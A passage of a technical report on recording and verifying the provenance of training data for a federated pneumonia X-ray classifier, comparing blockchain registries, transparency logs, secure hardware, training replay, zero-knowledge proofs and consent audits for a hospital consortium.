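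Both prices have changed a lot since 2020. Ether closed at $1,328.01 on 5 December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026). CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median gas price of 0.062 gwei on 26 November, while *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) reports daily averages near 0.5 gwei in April. The last row of the table uses the much higher prices that Oda (2026) assumed in *Attestream* for a newer system.

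| Gas price and ether price | One program (74,669 gas) | Whole surgical case (about 1.05 million gas) | 5,305 separate entries (about 396 million gas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gwei, $210 (as stated in 2020) | 1.6 cents | $0.22 | $83 |
| 10 gwei, $210 (as implied in 2020) | 15.7 cents | $2.21 | $832 |
| 0.062 gwei, $1,328 | 0.6 cents | $0.09 | $33 |
| 0.5 gwei, $1,328 | 5.0 cents | $0.70 | $263 |
| 5 gwei, $4,000 | $1.49 | $21.08 | $7,922 |

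The same entry costs over 200 times as much in the last row as in the third, so a vendor's quote in dollars is of little use without the two prices used to calculate it. The gas figures are more stable, though Ethereum's developers sometimes revise them. Smith (2026), in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027*, reports that the developers are investigating whether the next revision could break or disrupt thousands of existing contracts. Old log records would survive, but a contract that stopped accepting new ones would be a problem for a device maker that expects to update its file until 2044.

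The last column shows what Hospital B would pay to register each of its 5,305 X-rays separately. With a Merkle tree, it would register one top hash for the price in the second column. At 0.5 gwei, that is five cents instead of $263. Putting many images into each transaction would save at most 28%, because the images would share only the fixed charge of 21,000 gas per transaction.

The separate entries would also need links to the dataset. The system allowed about 1,200 parents per item because a transaction was capped at roughly seven million gas, which implies some 5,800 gas per parent. Linking all the images would therefore add about 31 million gas. Ethereum has since adopted *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024), which caps each transaction at 16,777,216 gas. If the gas per parent is unchanged, an item could now have nearly 2,900 parents, and B would need two intermediate datasets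 instead of five.

By the same estimates, recording all 52 items and 136 links in the consortium's graph on a public chain would take about 4.7 million gas, or roughly $3 at 0.5 gwei, so cost is a weak reason to avoid one at this scale. Much stronger reasons are that the descriptions would be public and that thousands of hashes of individual patients' images would be permanent. The gas figures also don't show how quickly the system would respond on a public chain. Lüthi and colleagues tested it only on a local network, where users don't have to wait for other people's computers to add the next block.

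### Registering each training pass

The system that Lo and colleagues built has no fees to speak of, since the three clients and the central server run the blockchain themselves. It records training as it happens. In each round:

1. Each client scales its X-rays, reduces noise, draws a sample and trains the shared model on it for one pass, called a local epoch.
2. The client hashes the resulting model, encrypts the hash and sends it to the registry contract with a "data version". It then trains for two more passes and makes an entry after each.
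3. The server averages the three models as usual and registers a hash of the result.

Three clients, ten rounds and three passes produce 90 local entries, and the server adds ten for the shared models:

$$3 \times 10 \times 3 + 10 = 100$$

The models themselves stay off the chain because of their size. ResNet50, one of the two trained networks, has about 25.6 million parameters, which take up roughly 100 megabytes. A hundred such models would add 10 gigabytes to every node's copy of the ledger, while their hashes take 3,200 bytes.

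The encryption in step 2 hides a client's hash from the other clients. The server can read the hash only after the client shares a key through another channel. An auditor needs the same key, so a hospital that later loses it can no longer use its own entries. For the consortium, this step adds more risk than protection, because nobody can work out a model's parameters from their hash.

The registry is meant to link each dataset and local model to the shared model they helped produce. But in the simplified code that Lo and colleagues published, entries have no field for a round number or a parent. The contract only numbers each client's entries, so the round has to be inferred from that number. Hospital B's entries 7, 8 and 9 should belong to round 3, but if its software crashed in round 2 and registered one pass twice, every later entry number would be off by one. In the accompanying description,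 clients also upload each model's test performance, but the contract has no field for that either. The missing fields would be easy to add.

### What the ledger cost in time

The researchers measured four operations on a permissioned chain that added a block every five seconds, running each test 100 times.

| Operation | Average | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client uploads an entry | 2.3 s | 2.3 s | 5.0 s |
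| Three clients upload at the same time | 3.4 s | 3.3 s | 6.5 s |
| Three clients upload one after another | 5.9 s | 4.2 s | 16.5 s |
| One client reads an entry | 4.3 ms | 4 ms | 17 ms |

A client spends nearly all of the upload time waiting for the next block. When blocks come every five seconds, a client that uploads at a random moment waits 2.5 seconds on average, which is close to the 2.3 seconds measured. Lo and colleagues attribute the 16.5 seconds to three uploads that landed in three consecutive blocks. Reading is hundreds of times faster because a client looks up the entry in its own copy of the ledger.

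If the clients stopped training until each entry was on the chain, 30 simultaneous uploads and ten by the server would add about two minutes to the whole project. But a program can begin the next pass while the previous entry is waiting, so speed is no obstacle for a few hospitals. These times come from a simulation and cover only the ledger. None of the four tests included an offline node, though a hospital's weekend maintenance could delay a round by far more than the blockchain does.

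### A data version that doesn't identify the data

The data version covers only a timestamp and the size of the data, so Hospital B could swap images without changing the version. Even if the size is measured in bytes, the hospital could match the old total by adding meaningless bytes to smaller files.

The value also changes when it shouldn't. If B copies the archive to a new server and the software reads the new file date, the same images get a different data version. An auditor who recomputed it would see a mismatch even though nothing was wrong.

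The contract stores the data version as free text, so Hospital B can put the top hash of its image tree there without changing the contract. The other members only need to update the program that fills in the field. The hash would commit B to particular images and diagnoses, although B could still train on different ones.

Even a correct top hash wouldn't describe what the model learned from in this system, because of the way it draws its samples. Rare diagnoses get more weight, so that the model doesn't simply learn to answer "normal". The weight for each diagnosis is the size of the shared test set divided by the number of test images with that diagnosis:

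$$w_{\text{normal}} = \frac{5{,}305}{2{,}541} \approx 2.09 \qquad w_{\text{pneumonia}} = \frac{5{,}305}{324} \approx 16.37$$

A pneumonia image is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be drawn as a normal one. Some images may come up several times in a pass and others not at all. Lo and colleagues compared training with and without the weights in six pairs of experiments. With the weights, accuracy on the test set rose in five pairs, in one of them from 64.28% to 75.76%, and fell in the sixth from 81.55% to 79.26%.

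A consortium that uses such a method should record the weights and the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. An auditor who has the seed, the exact program and the images in their registered order can work out which images each pass used. Without the seed, "trained on version 1.0" could mean that training used all 5,305 images or a much smaller selection.

### Recording the program: a Fabric design

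Neither system prevents a hospital from running the wrong training program by mistake. *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection* (Santin, Skarbovsky and colleagues, 2022) focuses on that problem. Its design uses Hyperledger Fabric, the permissioned ledger framework that Substra used before dropping its ledger mode.

A data scientist packages the training program with everything it needs to run and registers the package's SHA-256 hash on the ledger. Before each run, software at the participating organisation downloads the package, hashes it and compares the result with the registered hash. The software also creates a key pair for that run alone. The public key goes on the ledger, and the running program signs its results with the private key. A smart contract checks the signature before accepting the results. Other contracts record which organisations take part,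 which round they have reached and which finished models they produced.

For the consortium, this would catch Hospital C training with version 2.2 of a program after everyone else had moved to 2.3. It doesn't guarantee to the other members that the computation really ran on the data in question, although Santin and colleagues present the design as doing so. The organisation controls the computer on which the program runs, so a dishonest one could copy the private key out of the running program and sign whatever results it liked. The hash check has the same limit, because the organisation's own computer performs it.

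The design also puts the intermediate results on the ledger. In the example, these are decision trees, small models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Members use one another's trees to improve their own models. As with model updates, hospitals would do better to put only hashes of the trees on the ledger and store the trees elsewhere.

Santin and colleagues measured only how well the shared training worked. They divided 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, among 20 simulated organisations. Sharing trees raised average fraud-detection scores by 0.1 to 0.2 on scales from 0 to 1. An organisation with no fraud in its training data gained most. They report no figures for the ledger's speed or cost, so their results support federated training but don't show what the ledger adds to it.

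### Coordinating without a central server: Swarm Learning

Swarm Learning, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise and German medical researchers introduced in 2021, uses a permissioned blockchain mainly to run the training. A new hospital joins through a smart contract and receives the model. The members train it locally and exchange parameters directly, and a member chosen for each round merges them. Swarm Learning needs no company to fill the role of the consortium's coordinator.

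The researchers tested Swarm Learning on diagnosis from blood samples and chest X-rays, and the jointly trained classifiers did better than those of individual sites. A ledger used to admit members and choose who merges the models can show who was taking part, but it doesn't by itself record where Hospital B's images came from or what its patients consented to. A consortium that chose Swarm Learning would still have to add descriptions of its datasets.

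### Recording licences and deliveries

Some newer systems record agreements as well as files. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Ibis, which keeps three linked registries, one each for datasets, licences and models. Ibis runs on Canton, a permissioned blockchain that restricts who can see each entry.

A developer registers a dataset, recording its copyright owner and source address. A smart contract then looks for a licence and checks whether it is valid for the current date and the developer's location. If there is none, the system sends the owner a request, and both parties sign the licence digitally. After training, the developer registers the model with links to its datasets and to any earlier model it came from. Someone can therefore trace a model to its licences, or a licence to the models that relied on it.

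This is closer to what the device maker needs than a hash alone, because a licence can expire between two training rounds without any file changing. Sai and colleagues report that finding a model's datasets in Ibis took about 1.5 seconds and finding its licences about three, regardless of how many users and datasets the system held. Those searches follow links between registries, so the times aren't comparable with the four milliseconds for reading one entry in the X-ray system. Sai and colleagues also assume that each dataset has a single copyright owner. That assumption suits a photo agency better than a hospital, where the harder question is usually what thousands of patients agreed to.

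Attestream, the system that Oda published in September 2026, is for companies that sell a continuing stream of data, such as daily sensor readings. It makes four kinds of entry:

| Event | What the entry records | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The seller has assembled a dataset | 105,297 |
| Delivery | A particular buyer received its copy | 213,548 |
| Derivative creation | The buyer trained a model on that delivery | 176,768 |
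| Derivative distribution | The buyer passed the model to someone else | 161,473 |
| Full round | All four | 657,086 |

Both the seller and the buyer sign the delivery entry, so neither can later deny that the data were delivered. The consortium could also have both parties sign when the software company hands the finished model to the device maker. If only one of them signed, they would have no record agreed by both to settle a dispute over which version arrived.

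At Oda's assumed prices, a full round costs $13.14 on Ethereum itself and about 13 cents on a rollup, a network that processes transactions in batches and relies on Ethereum for security. At a gas price of 0.062 gwei and the ether price of early December, the same round would cost about five cents on Ethereum. The paper's conclusion gives 776,000 gas per round, but that figure is for an optional version that also turns every entry into a tradeable token.

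Unusually, Attestream gives no further data to a buyer who doesn't report a model within an agreed period. The contract checks this when the seller next tries to register a delivery, so no one has to pay for a separate monitoring transaction. In the published pseudocode, the contract marks the buyer as suspended and then cancels the transaction. On Ethereum, cancelling a transaction undoes its changes, including that mark. The contract would still refuse the delivery, but the chain would show only a failed transaction, not the suspension. Developers of contracts that reject entries should test for this, because an auditor may later want to see the refusal.

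Oda concedes that a buyer can register a meaningless hash and keep receiving data, so the reports may be worthless. He describes the rule as an incentive, not a proof of training. Registering such a hash takes about 177,000 gas, which would cost between one and two cents at November's gas price.

Attestream also gives each buyer a slightly altered copy so that the seller can trace a leak. In a test with 50 buyers, Oda identified the right one every time from a marked picture, even after heavy compression. But all the copies came from a single picture, and this kind of mark is known to survive cropping and rotation less well than compression. The hospitals have little use for the method because they don't send out their training images, and few radiologists would want X-rays deliberately altered.

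### The consortium's log for round 5

The consortium keeps its entries in a transparency log run by the software company, with three universities as witnesses. The hospitals, the software company and their programs made 12 entries before training, and each of the first four rounds added four more, so the log holds 28. A patient of Hospital B then withdraws her consent, and B registers a new version of its dataset before round 5 begins. The numbers below are invented.

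| Entry | Signed by | Item | Parents | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Hospital B | Prepared X-rays, version 1.1 | Entry 9 (version 1.0) | Top hash; 5,303 images; reason for the change |
| 30 | Hospital A | Local model, round 5 | Entries 8 (A's X-rays), 11 (training program), 28 (shared model, round 4) | Model hash; settings and seed; 5,305 images processed |
| 31 | Hospital B | Local model, round 5 | Entries 11, 28, 29 | Model hash; settings and seed; 5,303 images processed |
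| 32 | Hospital C | Local model, round 5 | Entries 10 (C's X-rays), 11, 28 | Model hash; settings and seed; 5,301 images processed, four files unreadable |
| 33 | Software company | Shared model, round 5 | Entries 12 (averaging program), 30, 31, 32 | Model hash; weight given to each hospital; test results |

The round starts when the software company sends each hospital the shared model from round 4. Each hospital hashes the model it receives and compares the hash with entry 28. This quick check would show if the company had sent one hospital a different model, by mistake or on purpose.

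The hospitals then train for three passes. Each hospital hashes its finished local model before masking it for secure aggregation, then signs its entry and submits it to the log. The log's registration policy should reject any model that names no dataset. It should also reject a model from Hospital B that still names entry 9, since entry 29 has replaced it. If the policy rejects an entry, the software company registers the rejection separately.

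A hospital sends its masked update only after it has a receipt from the log. A hospital that registered its model afterwards could wait to see how the shared model performed and then choose which file to hash. Once all three receipts and updates have arrived, the software company combines the updates, tests the result and registers entry 33. It records the weight given to each hospital's update because the hospitals no longer have equal numbers of images, and an auditor can't repeat the average without the weights.

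Each hospital makes one entry per round here, whereas the approach of Lo and colleagues would require three. The models from the first two passes never leave the hospital, so nobody else has a file to compare with their hashes. Recording them would increase the number of local entries over ten rounds from 30 to 90, and the hospitals would have to keep 60 more model files for the hashes to be useful.

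At the end of the round, at least two of the witnesses sign the log's new top hash.

If Hospital C's connection failed after it had registered entry 32 but before its update reached the software company, the company could continue with the updates from A and B, provided the secure aggregation method can remove C's masks. Entry 33 would then list only entries 12, 30 and 31 as parents. Entry 32 would stay in the log as a model that C trained but nobody used. The software company should add a note explaining why, because the unused entry will otherwise look like a mistake to later readers.

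## Checking that what was recorded is true

The five entries for round 5 could have valid signatures and receipts and still be false. In entry 31, Hospital B states that it processed 5,303 images, but it might have trained on only 2,000 of them to save time. To find out whether the entry was true when B made it, somebody has to check it against evidence from outside the log, which could come from patient records, a computer that B doesn't control or a repeat of the training.

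### How entries can be false

| Failure | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False origin | Hospital B adds 300 pneumonia images from the internet and registers them as its own | No matching examination in B's appointment system; a scanner model that B never owned |
| Data left out | Hospital C drops 200 cases on which its radiologists disagreed | Examinations that meet the agreed criteria but have no image in the hash tree |
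| One dataset registered, another used | Hospital A registers 5,305 images and trains on 2,000 | A training run that ends too soon; a repeat that produces a different model |
| Poisoned data | Someone labels pneumonia images as normal if they have a small mark in one corner | A second reading of the labels; possibly nothing until someone exploits the mark |
| Copied data | Hospitals A and B both register scans of patients who attended both | Matching hashes in a comparison before training, unless one hospital re-saved the files |
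| One party under several names | The owner of Hospital C enrols a clinic that has no images of its own | Shared owners, addresses or staff; updates that are suspiciously alike |

Most of these can happen by accident, but enrolling an empty clinic is unlikely to be an accident, and it benefits the owner. If the software company gives every participant the same weight, C's owner now controls half of the average instead of a third. Weighting by the number of images doesn't help if the empty clinic registers copies of C's X-rays, because C's owner then accounts for 10,610 of 21,220 images, again half.

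In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. Five organisations that sign a contract can largely prevent this by checking company registers before they admit anyone. The attack is harder to notice once training has started, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so nobody can see that two of them are similar.

### Signed statements and spot audits

A signed statement costs almost nothing and shows which organisation made a claim, but it is useful only if that organisation has something to lose by lying. Hospital B does, because the sample agreement requires it to pay for retraining if it knowingly or negligently gave false information. But a hospital that doesn't know its scanner is faulty will sign a false statement in good faith.

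An auditor can look for such errors without taking any data out of the hospital. The auditor draws random position numbers only after B has registered the top hash of its image tree, so B can't prepare those images in advance. B opens the images at these positions, supplies the 13 hashes that connect each one to the top hash, and shows the auditor each patient's record. The auditor compares the date, scanner, diagnosis and consent form.

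The sample can be surprisingly small. If 5% of B's entries are false (about 265 images), the chance that 59 random images include none of them is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

so the audit finds at least one with a probability of about 95%. At five minutes per image, that is five hours' work. If only 1% are false, the auditor needs 299 images for the same confidence. Rare problems easily escape. A sample of 59 would miss 40 deliberately mislabelled images nearly two times in three. It would also contain only three or four of B's 327 pneumonia images, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each diagnostic group.

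An auditor cannot find data that a hospital left out by sampling from the tree. To find omissions, the auditor has to draw patients from the hospital's list of examinations, decide which of them meet the agreed criteria, and check whether their images are in the tree. This assumes that the list is complete. Hospitals need the list for appointments and billing, so falsifying it for a training project would be awkward.

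Spot audits suit data that stay in the hospital, provided the auditor has a legal right to see patient records. But they check only the archive, and B could keep a flawless archive while training on other data.

### Records written by the training platform

The training software is better placed than hospital staff to record which files it read. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), a platform run by a neutral third party trains the model and produces a signed bill of materials for every job:

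1. An engineer submits a starting model, a dataset and the training settings.
2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, a machine that downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container.
3. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs, including the logs and test results, and puts the hashes into a signed record of the training step. The record follows in-toto, a framework for documenting how software was made.
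5. It writes the bill of materials in CycloneDX format, signs it and stores it with the model.

A verifier can check the signatures, or upload a dataset or model and have the platform compare its hash with the recorded one.

The engineer can upload files and settings but can't run programs on the worker, so there is no easy way to hash one dataset and train on another. This restriction makes the system less flexible, and the prototype handles only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression on tables and images. The X-ray classifier might fit, but a hospital with its own training script would have to wait for the operator to vet and add it.

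Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to the time for a job with five passes over the data and less than 0.2% for a job with 100 passes. Vandendriessche and colleagues varied only the number of passes in this test, and larger files would take longer to hash.

The record establishes which files the platform used, as long as the operator is honest, nobody breaks out of the container and nobody steals the signing key. All records in the prototype depend on a single key pair. The platform checks the structure of a dataset but not its quality or purpose, so a poisoned dataset in the right format passes.

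The design is a poor fit for the consortium because the engineer has to upload the data. Each hospital could install its own copy of the platform, but its administrators would then control both the machine and the key, so there would be no neutral observer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding secure hardware to the workers later, which would reduce this problem.

### Secure hardware that attests to code and data

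A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It keeps a running program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. The chip can also produce an attestation. At Hospital B, this would work as follows:

1. The chip hashes the training software as it starts.
2. The software loads B's images, hashes them, trains the model and hashes the result.
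3. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes, with a key that B's staff cannot read.
4. The device maker checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's keys and compares the hashes with those in the log.

If B had trained on other images, the report would contain a different dataset hash. The members have to agree beforehand on how the software computes the hash, so that the two values are comparable.

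Laminator, an early system of this kind, produces attested model cards. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) report in *PAL\*M* that it requires the entire computation to stay inside one protected area of an Intel processor. That works for small classifiers but not for models that need graphics processors or for datasets that don't fit in protected memory.

PAL\*M removes both restrictions. A dataset on an ordinary disk is a risk because somebody could change a file after the software hashed it and before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

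$$M = h(x_1, 1) \cdot h(x_2, 2) \cdots h(x_n, n) \bmod q$$

Here $x_1$ is the first record, $h$ is a hash function and $q$ is a large prime. Each hash also covers the record's position number, so swapping two records changes $M$.

In a test with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the hashing added about 24 minutes to a training run of nearly seven hours. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, it needed only one hash at the start, which added about three seconds. The hospitals could probably use this faster method, because 5,305 X-rays take up about 0.8 gigabytes if resized to 224 by 224 pixels with three bytes per pixel. Hashing lengthens short jobs by a much larger proportion. A preparation step that took under four minutes without it took over six with it.

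*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines secure hardware with a transparency log. Each attested step includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can follow a model back through training and data preparation. A modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log stores the results. Training took less than 8% longer in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. Atlas relies on an honest log operator. It had only limited support for attesting graphics processors and left distributed training to future work.

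### Attestation in federated learning

Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) designed ExclaveFL for the consortium's situation, where each participant trains on its own premises and might cheat. They object that ordinary attestation depends too heavily on secrecy. Suppose Hospital C's attested program opens an encrypted connection to the software company. C's administrator might extract the key through a side channel, such as tiny differences in timing or memory use. C could then send any update it liked, and the software company would still believe it came from the attested program.

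Their answer is the exclave, a protected area whose contents the hospital can read but not change. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security chip. After every task, the exclave signs a record of the hashes of the input, program and output. An auditor links these records where one task's output matches another's input. In round 5, B's training record would have to contain the hashes of the round-4 model, B's dataset and the agreed training program, and its output would have to match the next task's input. If B skipped a required cleaning step or the software company left out B's update, the auditor would find a missing or misplaced link.

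In tests with four participants and six small models, the protection slowed training by less than 12%. Checking the records of 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. Requiring every participant to run a filter for harmful text added 2% to GPT-2's training time, and the auditor could confirm from the hashes that the filter had run.

No current processor fully supports exclaves, because they need changes to the manufacturer's firmware. Guo and colleagues therefore used existing AMD processors to test a substitute with similar speed but slightly weaker security.

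Of the hardware designs, this one fits the consortium best, since the images stay in the hospitals and the records contain only hashes. It can also be combined with secure aggregation. But its threat model excludes advanced physical attacks on the chip, and those of PAL\*M and Atlas exclude physical attacks in general. This gap is larger for hospitals than for cloud customers, because the party under suspicion has physical control of the machine. Few hospitals could carry out such an attack, and fewer would attempt one for a pneumonia classifier, but drug companies competing over unpatented compounds might judge the risk differently.

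An attestation shows that a particular run took place, but not that it was the only one. Hospital B could train five times with different selections of images and submit the result it liked best. Requiring B to register its dataset and random seed before the round removes most of this freedom. The chip also can't verify where the images came from. Guo and colleagues say they don't try to detect data poisoned before training began.

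### Repeating part of the training

The simplest way to cheat during training is to send back an old model. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a design for federated learning on a ledger, uses a smart contract to compare hashes and flag participants who do this. The consortium could easily make the same comparison in its log, but a participant could evade it by slightly changing one parameter, which would produce a new hash.

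Repeating the training is a better test. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints of the model at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Since repeated training rarely gives an identical model, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

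Forgers can exploit this tolerance without training the model honestly, by constructing a series of checkpoints in which each short training step ends close enough to the next checkpoint. Researchers have since shown that such proofs can be forged, and both Guo and colleagues and *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cite this as a reason to prefer hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes checkpoint replay as having low overhead but says it offers only statistical assurance.

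Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to close these gaps in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. One of their methods makes the trainer commit to a random seed in advance, which leaves less room to choose a convenient training history afterwards. Models also temporarily fit the examples they have just seen unusually well, so in another method the verifier tests whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data the trainer claims it was just trained on. Their procedures caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then.

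The second method is similar to membership inference, except that the hospital agrees to the test. An auditor at Hospital B could compare the model B received at the start of round 5 with the one it produced. If B had skipped 3,303 of its 5,303 images, the model's fit should have improved less for those images than for the others. The method was developed for language models, so the hospitals would first have to find out whether the effect is strong enough with X-rays.

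The consortium already saves what a replay needs, because every round has a registered starting model, dataset, program, seed and result. An auditor can go to Hospital B, repeat round 5 on a machine there and compare the outcome with the model file behind entry 31. If B used the wrong data in every round, one replay should reveal it. If B did so in three of the ten rounds and the auditor repeats two at random, the chance of catching it is

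$$1 - \frac{7}{10} \times \frac{6}{9} \approx 53\%$$

Repeating two rounds at each hospital means redoing six of the 30 local training runs. The auditor needs access to the images and has to trust that the machine is running the agreed software. Starting from registered models makes forgery harder because B can't invent its own starting point. The software company supplied it, and the other hospitals received the same one. A handful of poisoned images may still change the result by less than the tolerance and so go undetected. If the poisoned images are part of the registered dataset, an exact replay reproduces the poisoned model.

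### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. Hospital B would first commit to its images and the model's parameters, much as it does with a top hash. It would then write the training step as equations between whole numbers, covering every multiplication, addition and intermediate result. Finally, it would prove that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments.

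The reader can check the calculation without repeating all of it. A neural network consists largely of long sums of products, and the sumcheck protocol can verify a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, or 20 rounds for about a million terms. In each round, the reader sends a random number and the prover must give an answer consistent with the earlier ones. A prover who cheated on the sum will almost certainly fail.

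The guarantee depends on mathematics rather than on the honesty of the operator or chip manufacturer, and the images never leave the hospital. The drawback is that proving is slow, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly. For logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* reports that proving takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as training.

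Recent systems reduce the computation needed by proving less. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses, but doesn't cover training. The paper also cites Kaizen, an earlier system that proves full training steps. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proves that a participant's model meets an agreed standard on the participant's own data.

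| System | What it proves | Model | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Language model of unreported size | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Performance on an auditor's text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
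| zkLLMPoT | Performance on an auditor's text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| PoCoFL, basic version | A local model meets a standard on committed data | Small classifier, four tiny images | 80 seconds |

Xia and colleagues, who collected several of these figures, warn that they come from different hardware and settings and aren't directly comparable. They estimate that producing a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. The zkLLMPoT times cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof. Checking a proof is much faster, taking under half a second for zkLLMPoT and 181 milliseconds for the final proof of a whole run in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*.

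Kaizen's figure is the best guide to how long full proofs would take the hospitals, since VGG-11 also classifies images. If Hospital B trains in batches of 16 images, each pass takes 332 steps, and three passes in each of ten rounds make 9,960. At 15 minutes per step, the proofs would take about 104 days. This estimate is rough because the consortium's network and images would differ from those in the test, but no hospital would accept a delay anywhere near that long between one model and the next.

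zkLLMPoT is quick enough, but it answers a question the device maker doesn't have. The trainer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test data, so it can't tune the model to the test. This is useful when a company refuses to hand over its model. The consortium's notified body can examine the classifier directly. And Liang and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover the training process, so a good score is no evidence of which hospital's images the model learned from.

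### A proof designed for hospitals

George and colleagues use a hospital consortium as their example. In the basic version of PoCoFL, Hospital B commits to its dataset and its update. It then proves that the updated model's error on the committed data is below an agreed limit, and that the dataset is as large as B claims. The software company can therefore base B's weight in the average on the proven size of its dataset. The company must also prove that it combined all the recorded updates correctly.

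To test the idea, they simulated 100 participants learning to recognise handwritten digits. In two rounds, 20 participants sent a model that always answered "0". With the rule in force, the shared model reached 49.4% accuracy by round 100, compared with 33.1% without it. The researchers left the cryptography out of these runs and timed it separately on four images of 28 by 28 pixels. Proofs for more demanding rules took up to 640 seconds, and checking any participant's proof took less than four seconds.

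The proof doesn't establish that B trained in the agreed way. An update obtained by another method would also pass if the resulting model did well enough on the committed images. The basic version also makes each hospital's update visible, which defeats the purpose of secure aggregation. Another version keeps the updates encrypted and takes B only 2.5 seconds per proof, but it limits the size of the update and doesn't test the model on B's data.

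Very narrow claims can be proved quickly. With *FedPoP*, a participant can show in about 0.06 seconds that it took part in training a model. The method works with secure aggregation and doesn't need a public ledger. It could settle a dispute over whether Hospital C took part in the project, but not one over what data C trained on.

ZkAudit is more useful for the device maker's questions. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, the trainer first commits to the dataset and the model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the data or the model. The device maker could ask how many of B's pneumonia patients were over 80 and get a count, with proof that it matches the records, without seeing any of them. The proof doesn't show that the records are accurate, so if the ages in B's files were wrong,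 the count would be wrong too.

### Consent, licences and representative data

The same limit applies to consent. Suppose Hospital B ignored a patient's withdrawal of consent after round 4 and left the patient's two X-rays in its dataset. A secure chip would still correctly attest that B trained on 5,305 images, a replay would reproduce the model, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid. B could add a "consent given" field to every image and prove that none was blank, but the proof would only confirm what staff had entered.

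Technical checks also cannot detect licence restrictions. If Hospital C bought 500 images under a contract that allowed research but not commercial products, every check would give the same result as for images that C was free to use.

Whether the data are representative depends on the patients the classifier will be used on. The hospitals can prove how many of their images show pneumonia, but the same number may be adequate for routine screening and far too low for an emergency department. To judge this, the device maker needs figures from the places where it intends to sell the device and medical advice on which differences matter. George and colleagues accept that their proofs don't show that data are genuine or representative, and leave both questions to data governance under Article 10 of the AI Act.

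The spot audit is the only one of these checks in which someone opens a consent form. Signatures on 59 forms don't prove that the other patients signed, or that "research and product development" covers what the device maker later does with the model. But the audit provides direct evidence on the question the hospitals are most likely to face in court, and it takes less than a day per hospital.

The consortium should therefore make audits its first expense, with one before round 1 and another after any large change to a dataset. Replaying two randomly chosen rounds at each hospital is a sensible addition, since the log already holds the details and the auditor is already on site. Attested hardware makes sense for hospitals that are buying new servers or already rent suitable ones. Zero-knowledge proofs of full training are too slow for this project, but the members can store the model files,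 seeds and exact dataset versions that a later proof would need.

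## Tracing a fault, answering an auditor and keeping the record readable

In March 2030, more than a year after the device maker began selling the classifier, Hospital B's data protection officer finds a problem with 400 of the hospital's X-rays. One of B's clinics was still handing out an old consent form in 2021. The old form covers research but not product development, yet B's log entry gives the newer form, version 3, for every image. B therefore had no valid legal basis for training a commercial product on those 400 images. They make up 7.5% of B's data and 2.5% of the consortium's:

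$$\frac{400}{5{,}305} \approx 7.5\% \qquad \frac{400}{15{,}915} \approx 2.5\%$$

The spot audit before round 1 should have caught this. A random sample of 59 images would contain four or five of the 400 on average, and the chance of missing them all is about 1%. In this invented case, the auditor checked that every form was signed but not which version it was.

### From 400 images to 38 models

B first blocks the images from further training and then finds out which versions of its dataset contain them. B's staff can't identify single images from the log, because it holds only one top hash per version. They have to compare the clinic's consent forms with the hospital's own list of images and their positions in the hash tree. They find all 400 images in version 1.0 (entry 9) and in version 1.1 (entry 29), from which B had removed only the two X-rays of the patient who withdrew.

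B can prove to an outsider that each image was in the tree, as long as it still has the files and their secret random values. The 400 separate proofs would take 166 kilobytes, almost as much as the full list of 5,305 hashes (170 kilobytes). B may as well hand over the list instead, since the random values stop anyone from recognising a patient in it.

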